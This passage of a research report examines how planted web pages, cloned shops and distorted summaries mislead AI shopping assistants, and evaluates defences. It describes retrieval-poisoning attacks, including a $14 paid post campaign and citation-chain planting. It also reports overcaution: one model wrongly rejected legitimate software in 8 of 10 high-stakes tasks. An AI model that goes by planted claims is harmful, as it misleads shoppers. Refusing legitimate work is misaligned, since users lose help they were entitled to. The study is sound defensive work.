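A follow-up test suggests that the invented method is not an exception and that products are less safe than they appear in this table. The researchers invented ten more subjects, including a snack shop, a toy, a bookstore and a television show, and published three posts about each. Nine of the ten reached at least one assistant. The exception was a scented storage box, whose name the assistants apparently misread. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% repeated a planted detail. DeepSeek did not cite any of the posts in either test.

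The result for the keyboard therefore doesn't mean that invented products usually fail. Only the real debate had already been written about by other people, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this existing discussion diluted the effect of their articles. One topic is weak evidence for this explanation, but the hot-dog case is consistent with it. The questions were also about the invented subjects themselves, and few shoppers would ask about a toy that doesn't exist. A page about an invented headlamp would face far more competition if the user asked for "the best headlamp". A repeated detail also doesn't show that the assistant endorsed it, since the researchers counted appearances and did not judge how the answer presented them.

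The site where a page appears can matter more than the number of pages posted. In a separate test, the researchers wrote matched pairs of articles about five obscure travel destinations. They put one article from each pair on a site that assistants often cited and the other on a site that assistants rarely or never cited. The assistants favored the article on the often-cited site every time. The most successful of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts before any assistant used one, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog produced no citation within a week. The BBC journalist needed only one blog post, perhaps because he chose a subject with no competing pages or because his site was already established.

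Deleting a false page doesn't immediately remove its content from an assistant's answers. The researchers deleted their 27 articles after eleven days, but Doubao was still citing the ones about the invented method four days later.

Anyone can also buy this service from firms like those that the Chinese consumer-rights broadcast behind FORGE exposed in March 2026. Liu and colleagues paid one provider $14 to promote an invented research technique called PedoSAT. Within 28 minutes, 13 posts had appeared on five sites. An hour after that, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details. This single purchase shows that the service can work, but not how often.

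The researchers reported their findings to all ten companies. The operators of Doubao, Qwen, Kimi, ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google AI acknowledged the report and indicated they would consider it in future work.

Assistants did better on false stories that many people have an interest in refuting. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The test used 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had promoted. The chatbots performed surprisingly well, although some of the AI summaries above search results called for more caution. A search can find the rebuttals of state propaganda that journalists and officials publish, but nobody publishes a rebuttal of an invented snack shop.

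### Fake shops in ChatGPT's answers

In June 2026, The Guardian reported that Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, had found links to copies of two British retailers' websites, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm, in ChatGPT's shopping results. According to TechSpot, a user who asked for popular Russell & Bromley bags could receive a list of styles, prices and links, some of which led to the copies. These sites took orders, delivered nothing and stole the buyers' payment details.

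It is less clear how the copies got into the answers. Shah (2026), in *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites*, quotes Anna Jones of Ask Silver, who thought someone might have deliberately "poisoned" the assistant with fake pages. Nobody has established this, although Freiberger presents it as fact in *ChatGPT Shopping Results Are Being Hijacked by Scammers*. A close copy of a real shop has the right brand, products and wording, so a search system could rank it highly even if the scammers were targeting only people.

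In *Cozy Sweater, Cold Scam*, Squire, a researcher at the security company F-Secure, describes the second case, which began with an advert in the app of a respected news outlet. Squire was looking at a green sweater with sheep on it, sold by an elderly craftswoman who was supposedly retiring and offering 70% off. An article in "Handcraft Weekly" told her story, but the publication was really a page on the shop's own website. Squire identified the shop as part of a known network of fraudulent stores that send overpriced junk or nothing.

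Squire then described the sweater to ChatGPT's Shopping Research feature, which had launched a few days earlier, and mentioned part of the shop's name. The assistant found the shop and reported that the sweater cost $59.99, down from $199, in a "70% OFF RETIREMENT SALE", with only six left. It also mentioned some negative reviews and recommended paying by credit card.

Squire fairly concludes that the assistant "took the bait", but the test was easy to fail. Squire asked about one particular shop, so the assistant was unlikely to suggest a better one by chance, and this was a single conversation. Most tellingly, the assistant had found negative reviews suggesting that the shop might be dishonest, but still repeated the shop's discount and stock level as facts. Recognising the advertorial would have helped, as would giving the reviews more weight than the seller's own claims.

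### Errors that the model adds

In the sweater case, every false statement that Squire quotes was already on the shop's page. In other cases, such as the orbit of Artemis II and the regional shops that didn't exist, the page is accurate and the error appears only in the answer. Both kinds of error can also occur together, as in FORGE, where models that had read pages with a false brand name added drop tests that no page mentioned. Comparing an answer with its sources can show where an error came from, but only if someone saved the pages as they were when the assistant read them, and published cases often omit these copies.

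Researchers at the University of California San Diego studied a less obvious error, in which a summary contains no invented facts but changes the overall impression. They had six language models summarise reviews and other texts. TUN's *Chatbot Bias Can Sway What You Buy, UC San Diego Study Finds* reports that 26.5% of the summaries changed the sentiment of the original, for example from mixed to positive. The models tended to give too much weight to the beginning of a text and leave out later reservations.

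An honest buyer of the Fennel 2 might start a review by praising its low weight and comfortable strap, and end by mentioning that it went dark after five hours. A summary that keeps the praise but omits the ending would mislead someone planning a ten-hour walk. A fake-review detector would not help, because the review is genuine.

The researchers also asked 70 people to read either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets, radios and headlamps. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. That is a difference of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%, though TUN describes it as "32% more likely".

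MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased* explains that the researchers looked for examples of extreme reframing, such as a clearly negative review that had become positive. The purchase figures therefore show how much damage a badly distorted summary can do, not the effect of a typical one. The models were also small or old, including GPT-3.5-turbo and a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Current assistants may distort reviews less often, but none of the other audits, including the AI Overviews study, measured changes in tone.

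### Why none of this gives a rate of harm

A rate of harm would require several numbers that audits don't collect. For fake shops, the calculation would be:

```
chance that a shopping question leads to a loss
  = share of shopping questions that resemble the tested ones
  × share of those answers that recommend a risky shop
  × share of users who then buy there and lose money
```

About 5% of the questions in Podqi's test produced a bad recommendation, but the test doesn't show how many real shopping questions resemble its own, or how many users who receive a bad recommendation lose money. If those shares were 1% and 2%, one shopping question in 100,000 would end in a loss. If they were 20% and 10%, it would be one in 1,000. Both pairs of shares are invented, and the audit gives no evidence for one over the other. Even the 5% is an uncertain measure of danger, because it includes abandoned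 addresses that can't yet take anyone's money.

The other audits are further from measuring harm. An assistant may cite an affiliate article and still give excellent advice, and an unsupported claim in an Overview may be true or trivial. To measure the loss from a poor recommendation, researchers would also need independent test scores like those in the British shopping experiment.

Reported cases can't show how often assistants are misled, because there is no count of all theuses in which it could have happened. A journalist who plants a false fact and fails to mislead an assistant usually has no story, so published attempts succeed more often than unpublished ones. Reported cases are also likely to include too many fake shops and too few manipulated reviews. Someone who pays for a handbag that never arrives will notice and may complain, but someone who buys a mediocre headlamp because an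 assistant repeated paid reviews will probably never find out why it was recommended.

The companies that run the assistants hold much of the missing information, including what people ask and which links they follow. Outsiders may eventually see some of it, because the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act on August 31, 2026. The Act requires such services to undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data.

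## Methods for separating evidence from the rest of a page

Developers can try to keep misleading content out of an assistant's answers when extracting the text of a page, ranking the retrieved pages, writing the model's instructions, or checking the claims and recommendations it produces. Researchers have tested remedies at each of these points, but most either reduced errors only a little or reduced them by throwing away a lot of good information.

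### Removing clutter at extraction

Main-content extraction keeps the article, product description or discussion on a page and drops menus, adverts, cookie notices and footers. Older extractors follow hand-written rules. For example, a block of long sentences with few links is probably main text, and a block that is mostly links is probably a menu. Names in the page's code also help, since designers often label blocks with words like "sidebar" or "comments".

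Newer extractors use language models. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Dripper*, trained a small one with 0.6 billion parameters. It works in four steps:

1. Software deletes scripts, styling, page headers and sidebars. It also deletes nearly all the attributes in the code, keeping only each element's class and ID.
2. It groups what remains into numbered blocks.
3. The model labels each block "main" or "other".
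4. Software copies the "main" blocks into the output.

The model produces only labels, so it can't add text that isn't on the page. The first two steps cut the average page from 44,590 tokens to 6,960, which reduces computation enough to make the method practical for many pages.

Researchers usually score extractors by comparing the words they return with the words a correct extraction would contain:

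```
precision = correct words returned ÷ all words returned
recall    = correct words returned ÷ all words in the main content
F1        = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)
```

Suppose a product description has 100 words. An extractor returns 80 words, 60 from the description and 20 from an advert. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 score is 0.67.

On a benchmark of 7,809 pages that the Dripper researchers built, their model scored 0.88. GPT-5 scored 0.90, and Trafilatura, a widely used rule-based program, scored 0.64. Foley (2026), in *WCXB*, compared 13 extractors on 1,497 pages and found that the kind of page mattered a great deal:

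| F1 score | Articles | Forums | Product pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| rs-trafilatura (rules, chosen by page type) | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| The Dripper model | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Trafilatura | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| ReaderLM-v2 (a language model that rewrites the page) | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

Foley developed rs-trafilatura and tuned it on these pages, which partly explains its lead here. It also came first among the seven extractors that Foley compared on 511 new pages.

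The best score on product pages is about the same as in the example above, where the extractor missed 40% of the description and let in part of an advert. One cause is that shops often store specifications as structured data for search engines, outside the visible text. On forums, some extractors remove the main content because they drop anything whose name in the code suggests comments. The same rule could remove customer reviews from a shop's page, including the paid reviews of the Fennel 2 but also the two honest reports of about five hours of light.

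A high F1 score doesn't show that an extractor protects an assistant from adverts. Foley removed advertising tags from the pages before the test, so the extractors weren't tested on many of the usual adverts. Every word also counts equally toward the score. The median product page in the benchmark has about 2,100 characters of main content, so losing the word "Sponsored" would hardly change the result.

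Extractors may even score better when they drop disclosures. *ReScraper* (2026) includes a rubric for judging extractors, which counts footers and advertising text as clutter. Under such a rubric, an extractor could drop the disclaimer at the bottom of an advertorial, keep the testimonials above it, and still get full marks. The Dripper method can also remove disclosures. It would remove the Quarry Pro box if the shop had coded it as a sidebar. If the box was in the main column and its label was stored in an attribute, the method would delete the label and might keep the advert.

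In the ACES mock shop, the sponsored label had only a small effect on what agents bought, so losing it would change few purchases there. But the assistant could no longer tell the user that a listing was paid for. Shops can avoid this problem by supplying the label as data. Hou and colleagues found that search results from JD and Taobao have a field that marks each advertised product, so software that can read it can identify ads directly.

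### Putting more credible pages first

Luo and Chen tested whether page order could protect models from the invented brands in FORGE. They sorted websites by who can publish on them. News outlets and manufacturers' sites went first, then shops and marketplaces, then sites with user-generated content. The models still received the same ten pages with the same text.

Across six open-weight models, the share of answers that recommended the invented brand fell from 50.4% to 42.1%, a reduction of about a sixth. The new order corrected 219 answers but introduced errors in 106 that had been right. Without these new errors, it would have removed about a third of the false recommendations.

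The new errors come partly from how FORGE works. The researchers altered whichever pages were in the top three, and roughly a fifth of those came from news outlets or manufacturers. Sorting by credibility moved these altered pages up. In real life, planting content on a forum is much easier than planting it on a manufacturer's site, so sorting by credibility might work better against real campaigns than it did in FORGE. It would work worse against advertorials on news sites, which it would treat as credible.

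The sorting was also crude. Luo and Chen classified 63 websites by hand and treated all others as commercial, so an unfamiliar blog ranked above a known forum. The effect of order also varies by model and attack. In SearchGEO, three planted sources that agreed with one another misled Gemini 3 Flash about as often at the bottom of the results as at the top, so moving them down would probably have achieved little.

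Ranking sources by type of site can also work against the user. An assistant that ranks forums low may discount one of the few places where people who have used a headlamp for a year describe what went wrong with it.

### Telling the model to be sceptical

A warning in the prompt is the cheapest remedy. Luo and Chen told models to be sceptical of unfamiliar brands that several independent sources did not support, and to give them less weight or leave them out. The models did worse. Across all twelve, the share of answers that named the invented brand rose by 10.5 percentage points. The six open-weight models improved by 3 points on average, but the six closed models got worse by 24:

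| Closed model | Normal prompt | Sceptical prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 28% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 53% |

Luo and Chen think the warning draws a model's attention to a strange name it would otherwise have ignored. This fits the results by product type, since the largest increase, 32 points, was for phones and computers, where models are good at recognizing the real brands.

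Another possible reason is that the invented brand passed the test in the prompt by appearing on three of the ten pages, which looks like support from several sources. About half of the real brands that models recommended appeared on fewer than three pages. A model that followed the instruction literally would therefore have kept the invented brand and dropped many real ones.

Some of the increase may also come from the scoring, which counts a model as fooled whenever its answer contains the invented name. Luo and Chen checked that such answers were real recommendations, but only for the normal prompt. A model told to be sceptical might name the brand to explain why it wasn't recommending it, and the scoring would count this as an error. It is unclear how often this happened, so the 24-point figure is weaker evidence of harm than it seems.

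Chen and colleagues got better results in SearchGEO with a longer prompt, based on guidance from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that works on software security. It ranked kinds of evidence in five tiers and told the model to check whether websites were authentic. It also required two or three independent sources for a claim, and warned that any web content might be hostile. The table shows how often three models endorsed the planted claim, without and then with the prompt:

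| Kind of planted content | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged authority | 27.3% → 25.0% | 22.7% → 18.2% | 25.0% → 4.5% |
| Apparent consensus | 72.7% → 54.5% | 34.1% → 13.6% | 29.5% → 6.8% |
| Citation chain | 65.9% → 68.2% | 61.4% → 45.5% | 45.5% → 25.0% |
| All six kinds | 31.4% → 24.6% | 20.1% → 12.9% | 17.4% → 6.1% |

The prompt helped all three models overall, but half of Gemini 3 Flash's improvement came from ignoring hidden text, which no human visitor would see. The prompt made no real difference to that model against the citation chain, in which planted sources cite one another.

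Gemini 3 Flash is the only model that received a defensive prompt in both benchmarks. Its error rate rose by 31 points in FORGE and fell by 7 in SearchGEO, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. Several other differences might:

- SearchGEO's prompt described what good evidence looks like, while FORGE's mainly asked for agreement between sources.
- Agents in SearchGEO could search again. Models in FORGE had only the ten pages, so a model that became suspicious had no way to check.
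- SearchGEO used a judge to decide whether an answer endorsed the claim, so a warning about the product would not count as an error.

Nobody has tried either prompt on the other benchmark, which would show how much the wording matters.

The software around the model can have as large an effect as the prompt. Chen and colleagues also ran the three models in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, with nearly standard settings. Forged authority then misled Gemini 3 Flash in 59.1% of cases, up from 27.3%, but misled the other two models less often. The researchers didn't determine which part of OpenClaw caused these changes. Developers therefore have to test a defence on the exact combination of model and software that users will get.

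Instructions may work better when they tell a model what to use than when they tell it what to ignore. In ACES, telling agents to ignore a product's position had little effect. When Allouah and colleagues also told them to prioritise price, the agents became much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" badge, though position still affected their choices. Users who know what matters to them can ask for it specifically, such as "at least ten hours of light" instead of "a good headlamp". But telling an agent to prioritise price also changes the user's request, so it doesn't help someone who cares about more than price.

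### Requiring sources to agree

A developer can check a model's recommendations afterwards and delete the doubtful ones, instead of asking the model to be careful. Luo and Chen tested two such filters. The first keeps a brand only if the same model also names it when given no web pages. The second keeps a brand only if it appears on at least four of the ten pages.

Both filters caught the invented brand at least 90% of the time, but they also deleted most of the genuine recommendations. The first removed between 62% and 79% of them, depending on the model, and the second between 52% and 73%. On average, a list of five genuine brands would shrink to about two.

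The first filter also defeats the purpose of searching. If an assistant may recommend only brands it would have named without searching, it can never suggest a product that came out after its training.

The results of the second filter depend heavily on the threshold:

| Pages that must name the brand | Invented brand caught | Genuine recommendations lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 49% |
| 4 | 90% | 63% |
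| 5 | 91% | 74% |

A threshold of four pages works well here because the researchers had put the invented brand on exactly three. A real developer wouldn't know how many pages someone had planted, and anyone who learned the threshold could plant one more. An extra page costs very little, as the $14 purchase of planted posts showed.

Counting pages doesn't show whether they are independent. A filter based on page counts would accept ten forum posts from one campaign but reject a careful test of a little-known headlamp by a single magazine. Chen and colleagues recommend tracing where each claim came from and whether the sources depend on one another. Their results show why this would be useful, since adding different-looking sources made attacks much more effective while repeating one source did not. However, they didn't build or test such a system.

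### Merging repeated claims

Sieve, one of the two parts of Antidote, deals with repetition at the level of claims. Hou and colleagues designed it to stop a product from rising in a ranking just because its reviews contain a lot of praise. A language model turns the reviews into a short profile before another step ranks the products:

1. The model splits each review into separate claims. Each claim has an attribute (such as the handle), an observation about it, and a positive or negative sign.
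2. It discards anything that isn't about a specific attribute, including general praise, claims of popularity and promises to buy again.
3. It gives claims with the same meaning the same label, even if the wording differs.
4. For each label, it records whether at least one review made a positive claim and whether at least one made a negative claim. It doesn't count how many did.
5. The ranking model receives these profiles, along with data such as prices, and never sees the original reviews.

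Suppose a kettle has five reviews:

- "Boils really quickly."
- "So fast, I barely have time to find a mug."
- "Best thing I've ever bought! Everyone needs one!"
- "Quick to boil."
- "The handle gets too hot to hold."

The third review contains no claim about an attribute, so Sieve drops it. Three of the others make the same claim, which leaves two distinct claims:

```
attribute       what about it      positive   negative
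boiling         speed                  1          0
handle          temperature            0          1
```

If the seller buys 50 more reviews that praise the kettle or say it boils quickly, the profile stays the same. But a single false review that says the handle stays cool would change the second line to 1 and 1. The ranking model would then receive conflicting evidence about the handle, with no sign that the seller paid for one side.

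The tests show both the strength and the weakness. Hou and colleagues took the product that a model had ranked last, in lists of about 50, and added general praise to every one of its reviews. With Sieve, it rose by only two places. When they told the model that wrote the praise how Sieve works, the product rose by five places with GPT-5.5 as the ranking model and by seven with Qwen3.5. In a harder test, they added false claims about specific attributes. The table shows how many places the product gained with GPT-5.5:

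| Share of reviews with a false claim | 20% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 13 | 28 | 40 |
| A warning in the prompt | 12 | 25 | 37 |
| Sieve | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Sieve greatly reduced the benefit of adding more false reviews, but it did little to reduce the effect of the first few. This result is expected from its design because, as Hou and colleagues state, Sieve doesn't check whether a claim is true.

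Merging claims seems to limit the effect of praise more than discarding empty praise does. When the researchers turned off merging but still extracted claims, general praise raised the product by 13 places with GPT-5.5 and 17 with Qwen3.5. If extraction had removed all the praise, there would have been nothing left to merge, so either some praise got through as claims about attributes or the ranking varied for other reasons.

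Sieve didn't make ordinary recommendations worse, which was the main problem with FORGE's filters. On products from Taobao, the share of GPT-5.5's top ten that matched an invented user's preferences rose slightly, from 56.0% to 57.1%, as judged by another language model. The models processed more text for each recommendation, up from about 87,000 tokens to 150,000, but the delay grew only from 20 to 23 seconds. A shop could also prepare the profiles in advance.

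Sieve ignores how many times a claim is repeated, so honest agreement doesn't count either. If 40 buyers independently report that a kettle leaks and one says that it doesn't, the profile shows one positive and one negative mark. Sieve treats every repetition as if it might come from a single campaign. This is safe when most repeated claims are fake, but it loses useful evidence when most are honest. A better system would count claims from independent reviewers and merge the rest, but that requires account and device information that shops don't share.

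### What developers ask of their models

Developers also publish rules for how their models should treat web content. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec give no authority by default to text from web pages and other tools. The model should treat an instruction on a page as information about the page, not as an order. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar rule and also asks Claude to use judgement about what it reads and be suitably sceptical of low-quality or unreliable websites.

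The rule about instructions targets prompt injection, so it doesn't stop a model from believing a false statement. Anthropic's request for scepticism covers false statements, but the model must still work out which websites are unreliable. That is difficult when a planted page looks like an ordinary buying guide. Both documents describe what the companies want from their models, and only tests can show how well the models do it.

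### The cost of rejecting too much

A rule against unfamiliar brands also excludes new companies and small shops. If one in 50 unfamiliar brands is planted, the rule removes 49 genuine brands for each planted one. Anthropic's constitution describes this kind of drawback and says an unhelpful answer should not be treated as automatically safe.

The model that best resisted manipulation in SearchGEO also rejected legitimate software. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only genuine search results and asked it which add-on to install in OpenClaw for ten high-stakes tasks, such as running a payroll or trading. In 8 of the 10 cases, the model wrongly treated OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe, and it didn't give a useful answer in any of them. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten well. When the results included planted pages about an invented add-on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the add-on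 every time, while GPT-5.4-mini gave the command to install it every time.

These cases don't show that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejects ordinary products 80% of the time. When the researchers changed four of the tasks so that the add-on only read information, for example by summarising flight prices instead of booking flights, the model no longer rejected OpenClaw in any of them, though it still failed to give a useful answer in three. It also made no false rejections in 11 cases about other software. The problem seems to occur only when the stakes are high and the model distrusts the product.

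A test that counts only successful attacks would give this model a perfect score, so developers comparing defences also need to measure how many genuine products each one rejects. Luo and Chen counted the real brands lost when they used their filters, but only in answers based on page sets that included the altered pages.

### The headlamp page again

The user in the opening example wants to know whether the Fennel 2 will last a ten-hour walk, and wants the assistant to order one if so. The shop's table lists 6 hours. The table below applies each remedy to that page:

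| Remedy | Effect on the Fennel 2 page | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Main-content extraction | Should remove the "customers also bought" strip. May remove the Quarry Pro box, its label or the reviews. | Tested on product pages, with a best F1 score of 0.67. The score doesn't measure whether answers improve. |
| Credible pages first | No effect within a single page. Could move an independent magazine test above affiliate articles and forum posts. | Removed about a sixth of false recommendations in FORGE. |
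| A general warning | Might make the model question "lasts all night". | Mixed: helped three models in SearchGEO and seemed to backfire on several in FORGE. |
| Agreement between pages | No effect within a single page. Across pages, it would count copies of the maker's waterproofing claim as support. | Caught most fakes in FORGE, but removed most genuine recommendations. |
| Merging claims | Reduces the two paid reviews to one positive claim about battery life. | Strong against repetition in Antidote's tests, weak against a first false claim. |

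Merging claims would also cause new problems here. The two honest buyers reported about five hours of light, but Sieve would reduce their reports to at most one negative claim about battery life. The profile would show one mark for and one against, without the five-hour figure. Sieve would probably also count the complaint about the older Fennel 1's strap against the Fennel 2, because it groups reviews by the listing they appear under. An assistant that used Sieve to rank headlamps would still need the original reviews to answer this question.

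Simpler steps would help this user most. The assistant has to match each battery figure to the right lamp, notice that the seller's own figure is 6 hours, and compare it with the 10 hours the user needs. It should then explain that the lamp won't last and not place the order. FORGE, SearchGEO, ACES and Antidote didn't test this sequence. The closest evidence is discouraging, since GPT-5.1 often paid inflated totals at a simulated checkout even after researchers had told it to add up the prices and stop if they didn't match the total. A developer could have ordinary software compare the hours and block the purchase if the figure is too low, but it would still depend on the model to pick the 6-hour figure instead of the 30-hour one.
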